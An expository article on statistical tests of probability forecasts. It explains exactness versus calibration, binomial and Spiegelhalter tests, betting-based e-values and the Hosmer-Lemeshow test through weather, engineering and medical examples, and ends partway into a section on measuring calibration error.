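# Statistical tests of probability forecasts: exactness, calibration, competing forecasts and safety limits

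## What a probability forecast claims and what a test can ask of it

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome the forecaster does not yet know. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, doctors tell patients their risk of a disease, banks estimate the chance of a large trading loss, and engineers estimate the chance that a reactor core melts. Statisticians can later test these forecasts against the outcomes. They use different kinds of test to answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

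Suppose a forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. A dry day would fit that forecast, but it would also fit a forecast of 2% or 40%. Rain would look worse for the forecaster, who could still reply that 10% never ruled it out. Foster and Vohra (2011) start from the same difficulty in *Calibration*, asking whether a forecast of a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it then rains.

A single outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with machine-learning models that sort cases into classes. If a model gives a case a 0.7 probability of belonging to a class, it is off by 0.3 if the case belongs and by 0.7 if it does not, so some error is inevitable. But if seven out of ten such cases belong, the result matches the forecasts perfectly. Höltgen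 (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, asks how a prediction of 0.6 differs from one of 0.9 when each event either happens or does not. The difference appears over many events, where people expect roughly 60 out of 100 to happen if the prediction is 0.6 and roughly 90 out of 100 if it is 0.9.

Even a long record of outcomes never contradicts a probability the way a black swan contradicts "all swans are white". A hundred wet days in a row are possible, though extremely improbable, when the forecast for each day is a 10% chance of rain. To count such a record as evidence against the forecasts, a tester needs a rule that connects small probabilities to actual events. The usual rule, which *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) traces to the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Cournot, is that an event of very small probability will, for practical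 purposes, not happen. But every particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in a million, and one of those sequences always happens. A tester therefore has to decide, without looking at the outcomes, which results would count against the forecast.

### True probability is relative to information

Some of the tests check whether a stated probability equals the event's true probability, meaning its probability given the information available when the forecaster issued the forecast. They don't require that probability to be a fixed property of tomorrow's weather that a perfect instrument could measure.

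In an invented town, for example, half of the mornings are cloudy and half are clear. Rain follows on 50% of the cloudy mornings and 10% of the clear ones, so it rains on 30% of all days. On a cloudy morning, the probability of rain is 50% for a forecaster who sees the cloud and 30% for one who knows only the town's long-run record, and neither is making a mistake. A third forecaster with fine enough measurements of the atmosphere might get close to 0% or 100% for the same day.

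The statistician Philip Dawid defends this view in *On Individual Risk* (2014), concluding that valid probabilities are relative to an information base and change with it. He gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty gene. Different background facts would have placed her in a different group of women, with a different probability. The view also explains how a forecaster can believe that the weather is fully determined and still sensibly quote a 30% chance of rain, since she cannot know the details that determine it.

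Höltgen extends the argument to gambling devices, where probabilities look most like physical facts. Giving each pocket of a roulette wheel the same probability means ignoring everything about the spin except the symmetry of the wheel. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more information about the spin, and they used it to predict roulette outcomes in real casinos.

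Statisticians have a formal version of the idea. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, describe a forecast as "ideal" relative to an information basis when it matches the distribution of the outcome conditional on that information. For a yes-or-no event, write Y = 1 if the event happens and A for the information. The forecast p is then ideal when

p = P(Y = 1 | A).

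A forecast is exact if it satisfies this equation every time the forecaster issues it, where A is the information the forecaster has at that time. Different forecasters may have different information, so *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) defines each forecaster's ideal forecast relative to that forecaster's own information. In the invented town, the forecasts of 50% and 30% for a cloudy day are both exact, which is possible only because they are based on different information.

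A test of exactness can work even if Dawid is right to deny that objective individual risks exist. The tester assumes that the stated probabilities are right, works out which patterns of outcomes would then be very improbable, and checks whether one of them occurred. None of these steps requires knowing a true probability. A reader who thinks of all probabilities as parts of a model can treat exactness as a claim about the model.

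### Exactness is stronger than calibration

People who judge forecasters usually ask for calibration, which is a weaker requirement than exactness. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability ω they use, events given that probability happen a fraction ω of the time. The standard definition comes from Dawid, who considered a long, in principle infinite, sequence of rain forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). For each ω, say 30%, p is the long-run proportion of rainy days among those on which the stated probability was close to ω. Plotting p against ω gives the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, p = ω.

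Real forecasters can be poorly calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on experts who made ten-year forecasts about politics and markets between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened only 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time.

An exact forecaster is calibrated in the long run. In the invented town, the forecaster at the window says 50% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones. Over many days, it rains on half of the cloudy days and a tenth of the clear ones, so both points of her calibration curve lie on the diagonal. More generally, if the true probability of rain is p on every day with a forecast of p, the frequency of rain on those days approaches p as they accumulate, even if the days are not independent. Dawid proved that a forecaster who derives each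 day's forecast from one consistent probability distribution, updated on everything known so far, must be certain that she will turn out to be calibrated. If that distribution is also the true one, she will be calibrated with probability one.

The reverse does not hold. The forecaster in the windowless room says 30% every day, and it rains on 30% of days, so his calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal. Yet given the state of the sky, his number is wrong every day, too low on cloudy mornings and too high on clear ones. Dawid used a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain to show that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. In a starker example from his later essay, it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one who says 0% or 100% and is always right.

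The formal definitions explain how both can pass. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), a prediction is calibrated if and only if it equals the expected outcome given some set of information. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) classes even the constant forecaster, whom meteorologists call "climatological", as ideal relative to no information. A calibrated forecaster is therefore exact relative to some information, but calibration doesn't show whether that information includes the clouds.

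Without the missing information, people make worse decisions. In an example of Höltgen's, carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 1 unit and going without one in the rain means a loss of 3, so carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. In the invented town, someone who relies on the constant forecast of 30% carries an umbrella every day and loses 1 unit on the 70% of days that stay dry, an average of 0.7 a day. Someone who relies on the forecaster at the window carries it only on cloudy mornings. The average loss is 0.5 on those days and 0.3 on clear ones (a 10% chance of losing 3), or 0.4 overall. Both people can predict their average losses correctly because both forecasters are calibrated, but the first person loses nearly twice as much.

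Calibration can also leave the probability of a single case largely undetermined. Jessica Hullman points out in a 2024 post on a statistics blog that several calibrated predictors may assign different probabilities to the same individual. A doctor who has examined the patient may have information that the model lacks, which would be a reason not to treat even a calibrated probability as final.

### The vocabulary of testing

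To introduce the statistical terms, suppose a gambler who suspects a coin is unfair tosses it 20 times and gets 15 heads.

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. Here it is that the coin lands heads with probability 1/2.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads, or 15 or more tails, in 4.1% of such experiments, so the p-value is 0.041. This does not mean that the coin has a 4.1% chance of being fair, because the calculation assumes that it is fair.

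A test's significance level is the highest allowed chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Statisticians often set it at 5% and reject the hypothesis when the p-value is at or below that level. With 20 tosses, the gambler then rejects at 15 heads but not at 14, where the p-value is 0.115. Dawid recalls that the statistician Ronald Fisher took a rejection to mean that either the null hypothesis is false or an event of small probability has happened, and saw this as evidence that the hypothesis is false. This is Cournot's rule with "very small" relaxed to 5%.

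Power is the chance that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a test with 20 tosses rejects the hypothesis that it is fair in only about 42% of experiments. With 100 tosses and the same 5% level, the power rises to about 98%. A failure to reject after 20 tosses is thus weak evidence that the coin is fair, since a coin this biased would pass the test more than half the time.

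The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The gambler's 15 heads and 5 tails are about 12 times as probable if the coin lands heads 70% of the time as if it is fair. Unlike a p-value, the likelihood ratio can't be calculated without specifying a second hypothesis.

If it rains after a forecast of a 10% chance of rain, the p-value is 0.10, which is too high to reject the forecast at the 5% level. A dry day gives no reason to reject it either. A 5% test based on this one day therefore has no power, whatever the true probability of rain. Rain is still some evidence for a rival forecast of 50% over this one, because it is five times as probable under the rival. If the forecast had been 1%, one wet day would have been enough to reject it at the 5% level, though the forecast might still have been right and the rain due to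 chance.

### Five claims and their null hypotheses

The same record of forecasts and outcomes can be used to test at least five different claims. Each row of the table gives one claim, the null hypothesis used to test it, and what rejecting that hypothesis implies. Any rejection may be a false alarm, at a rate no higher than the test's significance level.

| Claim at issue | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
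|---|---|---|
| The stated probability is exact | Each stated probability equals the event's true probability given the information then available | At least one stated probability was wrong |
| The forecaster is calibrated | Events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time, for every p used | For some stated value, events happen more often or less often than stated |
| At least one of several forecasts is exact | One or more members of a named set of forecasts is exact | No forecast in the set is exact |
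| One forecast is no better than another | Forecast A has an average score no better than that of forecast B | A scores better than B, whether or not either is exact |
| The probability lies on a given side of a limit | The true probability is at or above the limit | The true probability is below the limit |

The tools differ from row to row. The basic test of exactness is the binomial test, which uses the number of events that happened. Tests of calibration often group forecasts of similar size into bins. Comparisons of two forecasts use proper scores, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest for a forecaster who states the true probability. In the row on limits, the choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. The tester can also reverse the null hypothesis in that row and presume that the probability is at or below the limit, in which case a rejection shows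 that it is above.

A hypothetical pump shows how much the answers can differ. Given everything in its maintenance records, its chance of failing in any one year is 4%, and the regulator requires that chance to be below 5%. Two engineers read the records, and the first forecasts 2% while the second forecasts 10%. Neither forecast is exact, so the hypothesis that at least one of them is exact is false. If the first engineer forecasts 2% for many such pumps, the pumps fail about twice as often as forecast, so the engineer is not calibrated. Under the usual proper scores, the first engineer still scores better on average than the second. The pump meets the regulator's limit even though both forecasts are wrong.

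Twenty years without a pump failure would not be enough to reject an annual failure probability of 2%, 4% or 10% at the 5% level. If failures in different years are independent, a pump with a 4% annual chance of failure has about a 44% chance of getting through 20 years without one. That figure rises to about 67% if the annual chance is 2%, as the more optimistic engineer believes, and falls to about 12% if it is 10%.

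## Testing whether a stated probability is exact

### One probability, many events

The simplest test of exactness applies to a forecaster who gives many events the same probability. Suppose she announces a 10% chance of rain for each of 100 days, each time on the evening before. If her forecasts are exact, the number of wet days follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k wet days out of n is then

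P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where p is the stated probability and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of n. With 100 days and p = 0.1, the most likely count is 10, but even that count has a probability of only 13%. A tester should expect some distance between the count and 10, and has to decide in advance how much is too much.

A two-sided test checks for forecasts that are too low or too high. At the 5% level, it allows a false-alarm rate of at most 2.5% in each direction. If the forecasts are exact, the chance of 17 or more wet days is 2.1% and the chance of 16 or more is 4.0%, so the test rejects at 17 or more. The chance of 4 or fewer is 2.4% and the chance of 5 or fewer is 5.8%, so it also rejects at 4 or fewer. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 4.4%. *TCE* (2023) treats this binomial test as the standard way to check whether an event has a given probability,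 and uses it to build a measure of calibration error for machine-learning models.

The range between the cut-offs is wide. If a forecaster says 10% when the true chance of rain is 15%, the average count is 15, which lies inside the range, and the test rejects the forecast in only about 33% of such records.

The tester can estimate how many days he needs by approximating the binomial distribution with a normal (bell-shaped) curve. If he worries only about forecasts that are too low, he can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end. Suppose he wants 80% power against a true probability of 15%.

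- If the forecasts are exact, the count averages 0.10n with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.3√n. A normal variable is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5% of the time, so the cut-off is 0.10n + 1.645 × 0.3√n.
- If the true probability is 15%, the count averages 0.15n with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.357√n. It exceeds the cut-off 80% of the time if the cut-off is 0.842 standard deviations below that average, at 0.15n − 0.842 × 0.357√n.

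Setting the two expressions for the cut-off equal gives 0.05n = 0.795√n, so √n is about 15.9 and n is about 250. Because counts are whole numbers, the exact binomial calculation gives a slightly larger n. Rare events need much longer records. For a stated probability of 1% and a true probability of 1.5%, the same calculation gives about 2,800 events.

With a very long record, by contrast, the test can reject a forecast for an error that few users would care about. If the forecast is 10% every day and the true chance of rain is 10.5%, then over 100,000 days the number of rainy days will exceed the expected 10,000 by about 500. That is more than five standard deviations, so the test will almost certainly reject. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, call perfect prediction an unrealistic benchmark for this reason. They expect significant departures from it whenever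 the record is long, and say these departures reveal little about how good the forecasts are.

### Events with different probabilities

Most forecasters change their number from one event to the next, so the binomial formula no longer applies to the whole record. The idea behind it still does. Let y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecasts are exact, the expected number of events is the sum of the stated probabilities, and each event adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the count. The tester can then calculate

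Z = Σ(y − p) / √Σp(1 − p),

which is the surplus of events over the number forecast, measured in standard deviations. For an exact forecaster with a long record, Z follows approximately the standard normal distribution, which lies outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The approximation can matter near the cut-off. With 100 forecasts of 10%, 16 wet days give Z = 2, just enough to reject, while the binomial test above would need 17.

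Because this Z uses only the total, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 20% and another 100 a probability of 80%. If 30 of the first hundred happen and 70 of the second, she is overconfident in both groups. But her forecasts imply an expected total of 100 events, and 100 happened, so Z is zero.

The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a different test in 1986. It starts from the Brier score, the average of (y − p)² over all the forecasts. If a forecast is exact, the expected value of (y − p)² is p(1 − p). The difference between the actual and the expected value simplifies, because y² = y when y is 0 or 1:

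(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p).

Adding up these differences and dividing by their standard deviation gives Spiegelhalter's statistic,

Z = Σ(1 − 2p)(y − p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p).

It differs from the plain Z only in the weight 1 − 2p, which is close to 1 for forecasts near 0%, zero at 50%, and close to −1 near 100%. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) notes that confident predictions therefore count most. The rest of the Brier score, the average of p(1 − p), depends only on the forecasts, which is why *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) warns against equating a good Brier score with good calibration.

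An employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus derives the same difference in a post, starting from the score a forecaster should expect if she believes her own numbers. An overconfident forecaster tends to score worse than she expects, which makes Spiegelhalter's Z positive. An underconfident one, whose forecasts are on the right side of 50% but too close to it, tends to score better than she expects. Someone who always says 50% expects a Brier score of 0.25 and gets it whatever happens, so the difference is always zero and the test can't reject.

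The table shows both statistics for the forecaster with 100 forecasts of 20% and 100 forecasts of 80%.

| Events that happen, out of 100 at 20% and 100 at 80% | Plain Z | Spiegelhalter's Z |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and 70 (overconfident at both ends) | 0 | 3.5 |
| 30 and 90 (too low at both ends) | 3.5 | 0 |
| 30 and 80 (too low at 20% only) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Spiegelhalter's test easily rejects the overconfident forecaster's probabilities, but gives no evidence against forecasts that are ten percentage points too low throughout. In the last row, neither statistic reaches 1.96, because the accurate forecasts of 80% add noise but no surplus. A test of the 20% forecasts alone would give Z = 2.5 and reject them.

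*The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study* describes a model built to help ambulance crews decide at the scene whether a patient needs to go to hospital. The first version had a Spiegelhalter's Z of −3.668. The researchers then adjusted a weight in the model to bring Z as close to zero as possible, and it fell to 0.111 in size. But the ratio of observed to expected events was still 1.042 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.07). That interval excludes 1, so the predicted total was off by more than chance would easily explain, even though Spiegelhalter's test no longer found a problem. The small Z was also weak evidence in the model's favour, since the researchers had chosen the weight to produce it.

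A tester who doesn't know which error to expect can look at the running total of y − p instead of the final total. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, add up y − p, and record the running total's largest distance from zero. For the overconfident forecaster in the table, the total climbs to 10 after the 20% forecasts and falls back to zero after the 80% forecasts. Divided by the standard deviation used in the plain Z, the peak is 1.8. An exact forecaster has an average peak of about 1.25 in long records and exceeds 2.24 about 5% of the time, so this test would not reject the overconfident forecaster after 200 events. With four times as many events and the same error rates, the peak would be 3.5 and the test would reject. The running total can reveal many more kinds of error than Spiegelhalter's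 Z, but it needs more data to detect the overconfidence in this example.

None of these statistics would detect the error of the forecaster in the windowless room, who says 30% whatever the weather. His forecasts imply the right total number of wet days, and grouping days by forecast doesn't help because he always gives the same one. A tester can still catch the error by testing a subset of days, such as cloudy mornings. Of 100 cloudy mornings, about 50 turn wet when his forecasts imply 30, which gives Z = 4.4. Dawid, in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, allows any rule that selects days using earlier outcomes and forecasts, such as choosing days that follow two wet days and have a forecast below 50%.

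All of these choices except the running total are cases of one formula, which Lai and colleagues credit to a 1993 paper by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid:

Z = Σw(y − p) / √Σw²p(1 − p).

The tester chooses the weight w for each event before its outcome is known. Setting w = 1 for every event gives the plain Z, and w = 1 − 2p gives Spiegelhalter's. Setting w = 1 on some days and 0 on the rest tests only the days with w = 1. The weights may depend only on information the forecaster had. The forecaster in the windowless room could not see the clouds, so a rejection based on cloudy mornings does not show that his 30% was wrong given what he knew.

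### When events depend on one another

Textbook versions of these tests assume that the events are independent, but wet days come in spells. The tester doesn't need independence, however, if the forecaster issues each forecast after learning the earlier outcomes.

Exactness is relative to what the forecaster knows, and when she issues tomorrow's forecast she already knows whether it rained today. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, and she forecasts accordingly. The outcomes depend strongly on one another, but the expected value of tomorrow's error, y − p, is zero whatever happened today, because her forecast already takes today's weather into account. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, so their variances add, as the formula for Z requires. Because each error has an expected value of zero given the past, the running total of the errors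 is what mathematicians call a martingale. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid used a central limit theorem for martingales to prove that the weighted Z approaches the standard normal distribution under mild conditions, whatever process produces the weather.

When the stated probability is always the same, the binomial distribution holds exactly for the number of events that occur. Dawid showed this in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* with forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature. Each evening the forecaster names a median, a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. Since she gives a 50% chance whatever happened on earlier days, her probabilities imply that the events are independent, like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum exceeds her median on 80% of days over a long period, the record conflicts with her forecasts, and she can't explain it by saying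 that warm days come in runs.

Without feedback, a forecaster can fairly state her uncertainty about each quantity and still fail a test that assumes her errors are independent. Dawid contrasts the daily forecaster with someone who estimates a batch of unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR, before learning any of the answers. If 80% of the true values exceed the stated medians, a binomial test would reject. But the estimates all come from the same person, who may tend to guess low, so the errors may be related even though the quantities are not.

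Overlapping questions cause the same problem in a record of dated forecasts. Someone who forecasts every month whether a recession will begin within the next year issues eleven more forecasts before the first one resolves. A single recession can make "yes" the correct answer to a dozen of these questions.

As an extreme example, suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions in ten batches of ten. All the questions in a batch have the same outcome, and she answers them before learning how any of them turn out. Each has a true probability of 10%, so her forecast of 10% is always exact. But the number that come true can only be a multiple of ten, and the binomial test with cut-offs at 4 and 17 accepts her only if exactly one batch comes true. That happens 39% of the time, so the test rejects an exact forecaster 61% of the time instead of 5%. The tester could avoid this by counting each batch as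 one event, but that would leave ten events instead of a hundred, and the test would have very little power.

### A single event

Some of the most important forecasts are about events that will happen at most once. If an engineer gives a dam a 1% chance of failing this year and it fails, the p-value is 0.01, and a test at the 5% level rejects her forecast. Three things limit what we can conclude from this rejection.

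Rejecting a forecast of 1% gives almost no indication of the true probability. The failure is twice as probable under a forecast of 2% as under 1%, and fifty times as probable under 50%. The test does not distinguish between 2% and 50%, although an owner of other dams would respond very differently to those two numbers.

How much someone should doubt the engineer after the failure depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the owner was 95% confident that the engineer's 1% was exact and gave a 5% chance to a rival estimate of 20%. After the failure, the probability that the engineer was right is (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20), or about 49%. If the rival estimate were 2% instead, that probability would be about 90%, although the p-value is 0.01 in both cases.

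Finally, the tester must choose which forecast to test before the event. An exact forecaster who gives 1% to each of 100 independent events has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. A critic who waits for one to happen and then tests only that forecast will always reject it. A fair test would include all 100 forecasts, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject only if four or more of the events happened.

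If the dam doesn't fail, the test cannot reject the stated probability, so its power equals the true probability of failure. If the engineer says 1% and the true probability is 5%, the test will detect her error 5% of the time.

A long record can discredit a forecaster much more thoroughly than a single outcome can. Forecasters who work from one consistent probability distribution are certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Dawid argues in *On Individual Risk* that if calibration fails, something they were sure of has not occurred, and this discredits the whole distribution. The engineer, by contrast, gave the dam a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, so she was never sure that it would hold.

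### Betting against the forecaster

The binomial and Z tests assume that the tester fixed the number of events in advance. People who monitor forecasts often check the record every month and raise the alarm as soon as it looks bad. This practice, called optional stopping, invalidates an ordinary p-value because every look is another chance of a false alarm. If a tester calculates Z at five equally spaced points and rejects the first time it falls outside ±1.96, the chance of rejecting an exact forecaster is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and a tester who never stops looking will almost certainly reject eventually. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) raise this objection to the usual tests of inflation forecasts in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, since analysts tend to run those tests whenever they start to worry about a model.

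Another kind of test lets the tester look at the results as often as he likes. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, the mathematician Vladimir Vovk writes that to test a forecaster, "we gamble against him". *Axioms for validity* (2026) describes Glenn Shafer's version, in which the forecaster acts as a bookmaker and a skeptic places bets.

Suppose the forecaster says the chance of rain is 10%. At her odds, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 10 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 90 cents. The skeptic starts with $1 and thinks the chance is 15%, so he spends 15% of his money on rain tickets and 85% on dry tickets. If it rains, his wealth is multiplied by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5. If it stays dry, it is multiplied by 0.85/0.90, or about 0.944. He repeats this every day with all the money he has then.

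For a stated probability p and a rival probability q, the skeptic's wealth is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio of the rival to the forecast for one event, so the skeptic's wealth is the likelihood ratio for the whole record. Both p and q can change from day to day, as long as the skeptic chooses q before he sees the outcome.

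If the forecast is exact, the bet is fair. The expected multiplier in the example is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, and the skeptic's expected wealth stays at $1 however long he plays. His wealth is therefore an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) stresses that no betting strategy gives the skeptic an expected profit against an exact forecaster. If he does become rich, that is evidence against the forecasts.

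Ville's inequality, named after the French mathematician Jean Ville, implies that if the forecasts are exact, the chance that the skeptic's wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose he stops playing as soon as he has $20. The bets are still fair, so his expected wealth is still at most $1. A chance above 5% of reaching $20 would by itself raise that expectation above $1, so the chance can't be more than 5%. A tester who rejects when wealth reaches $20 therefore has a test at the 5% level, no matter how often he checks it or for how long. The test doesn't require a normal approximation, and if each forecast is made after the earlier outcomes are known, the outcomes don't have to be independent.

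The time it takes to reach $20 depends on how wrong the forecasts are. Since the multipliers compound, the useful quantity is the average daily change in the logarithm of wealth. If the true chance of rain is 15%, as the skeptic believes, that average is

0.15 × ln(1.5) + 0.85 × ln(0.944) ≈ 0.0122.

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so average log wealth reaches that value after about 245 days. If the 10% forecast is exact, log wealth falls by an average of 0.0109 a day, and a typical skeptic has about 7 cents left after 245 days.

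The 245 days can't be compared directly with the 250 events that the fixed one-sided test needed, because luck makes some skeptics reach $20 earlier than others, and only somewhat more than half will have reached it at some point by day 245. For an 80% chance of having reached it, a skeptic needs roughly 50% more days than the fixed test. With 17 wet days in 100, the two-sided binomial test would reject, but the skeptic would have only $8.60 and would need 19 wet days to have $20. However, he can stop early if the forecasts are very wrong. If the true chance of rain is 30%, average log wealth reaches the target after about 37 days, even though his rival estimate of 15% is also wrong.

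A skeptic who bets on a badly chosen rival probability can fail to detect a wrong forecast. Suppose the forecast chance of rain is 10% and the true chance is 15%. If he bets on 50%, he loses money on average in log terms, even though the forecast is too low. If he bets on 100%, he loses all his money on the first dry day. *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026) notes of such bets in medical trials that he can't continue without money. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares choosing a bet to choosing an expected treatment effect when planning a trial, which also determines how many patients the trial needs.

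The skeptic can hedge by splitting his dollar between rival probabilities, perhaps putting 50 cents behind 15% and, in case the forecast is too high, 50 cents behind 5%. His total wealth is still an e-value, because both bets are fair if the forecast is exact. But the half behind 15% now has to grow fortyfold to reach $20 on its own, which takes about 300 days instead of 245 by the same calculation.

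Sequential betting can also catch errors that cancel over time. If a forecaster's probabilities are too low for two years and too high for the next two, the four-year total may look perfect. A skeptic who bets on higher probabilities may reach $20 in the second year, and later results don't reverse that rejection. Grob and colleagues used e-values to test calibration and found evidence against some inflation models during major economic breaks. Tests on the full sample often missed this evidence.

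Overlapping forecasts make the bets harder to combine, as they do for Z. When a forecaster makes a twelve-month-ahead inflation forecast every month, the skeptic has to place eleven more bets before he learns the result of the first, so he can't reinvest his winnings each month. Grob and colleagues describe one solution, which is to run twelve separate games, each using every twelfth forecast, so that within a game each bet is settled before the next one starts. The test then uses the average of the highest wealth reached in each game. Ville's inequality applies to each game but not to this average, so the threshold has to rise by a factor of e × ln(12), where e is about 2.718. For a test at the 5% level, the average has to reach about $135 instead of $20.

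## Testing whether a forecaster is calibrated

A test of exactness starts from a full list of probabilities, one for each event. A test of calibration starts from less. Write P for the forecast and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The null hypothesis is

E[Y | P] = P,

which means that among events with the same forecast, the expected fraction that happen equals the forecast.

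Many states of the world fit this hypothesis. In the invented town, where half of the mornings are cloudy, the forecaster in the windowless room always says 30%. He is calibrated if the chance of rain is 50% on cloudy mornings and 10% on clear ones, or 60% and 0%, or any other pair that averages 30%. For his forecasts to be exact for someone who can see the sky, the chance would have to be 30% on both cloudy and clear mornings.

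Medical statisticians use a hierarchy of calibration, which Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024) describe in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*. Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency. Moderate calibration is the hypothesis stated in the equation above. Strong calibration requires the forecast to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which makes it close to exactness. Van Calster and colleagues, who proposed the hierarchy, considered strong calibration neither achievable nor strictly desirable and recommended aiming for moderate calibration.

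The weaker hypothesis also lets the tester assume less about the errors. An exact forecaster who learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast makes uncorrelated errors, but a calibrated forecaster's errors may be correlated. Suppose the town's sky comes in ten-day spells, each equally likely to be cloudy or clear. The man who always says 30% is still calibrated, but his errors within each spell are now correlated. In a record of 100 days, the plain Z of the previous section falls outside ±1.96 about 26% of the time instead of 5%.

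*A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) sets out the two ways testers can deal with this. They can assume that the pairs of forecasts and outcomes are independent draws, which is reasonable for a sample of unrelated patients. Or they can strengthen the null hypothesis, so that each forecast must be right on average given all earlier forecasts and outcomes as well.

### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

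If a forecaster gives only a few different probabilities, the tester can run a binomial test on each. But most statistical models almost never give the same forecast twice, so the tester has to group similar forecasts. The best-known way to do this is the four-step Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which is still common in medical research.

1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest.
2. Divide them into groups, usually ten groups of equal size.
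3. In each group of n forecasts, add up the forecasts to get the expected number of events, E, and count the events that happened, O.
4. Add up (O − E)²/E + (O − E)²/(n − E) over all the groups, and compare the total with a chi-squared distribution.

The chi-squared distribution describes the sum of several squared standard normal variables, and its degrees of freedom are the number of variables. Here the number of degrees of freedom equals the number of groups, or two fewer if the tester uses the same data to fit the model and to test it.

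*A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a weather record from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts into ranges of ten percentage points. The table below merges these ranges into five groups and treats each forecast as the midpoint of its original range.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Expected wet days | Actual wet days | Contribution to the statistic |
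|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 22 | 3.3 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 20–39% | 49 | 14.1 | 13 | 0.11 |
| 40–59% | 28 | 13.9 | 16 | 0.63 |
| 60–79% | 22 | 15.0 | 17 | 0.84 |
| 80–100% | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.22 |

Silva Filho and colleagues plot these groups and observe that the higher forecasts look about ten points too low. The test gives no evidence that this is more than luck, since the contributions add up to about 2.0 and the 5% cut-off for five groups is 11.1. The chi-squared approximation is poor for a group of only two forecasts, but the total is far below the cut-off. Other groupings lead to the same conclusion. The statistic is about 2.1 with the nine original ranges that contain forecasts (cut-off 16.9) and 1.1 with two groups (cut-off 6.0).

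The result can depend on how the tester groups the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 10% and another 100 a probability of 20%, and 18 of the first hundred happen but only 12 of the second. With two groups, the contributions to the test statistic are 7.1 and 4.0, and the test clearly rejects calibration. If the tester puts all 200 events in one group, the expected and actual numbers are both 30, so the statistic is zero.

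Using many small groups can also make the test less likely to detect miscalibration. Suppose all the forecasts are slightly too low, so that the number of events is expected to exceed the forecast total by 2.5 standard deviations. A test with one group detects this about 71% of the time. If the surplus is spread evenly over ten groups, the test detects it only about 33% of the time, because each group adds noise and the cut-off rises from 3.8 to 18.3.

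When a calibration test groups forecasts, its result can depend heavily on how they are grouped. Henzi and colleagues showed this with predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan in 2005. For a single prediction method, different natural groupings gave p-values from 0 to 0.91, so a researcher could have chosen the result by choosing the groups. Fixing the groups in advance prevents this, but the choice still determines which errors the test can detect.

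### Simulating a calibrated forecaster

A tester may prefer to measure how far a forecaster is from calibration. The most common measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the forecasts and the frequencies of the events. Its value is hard to interpret by itself because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has some error in a finite record.

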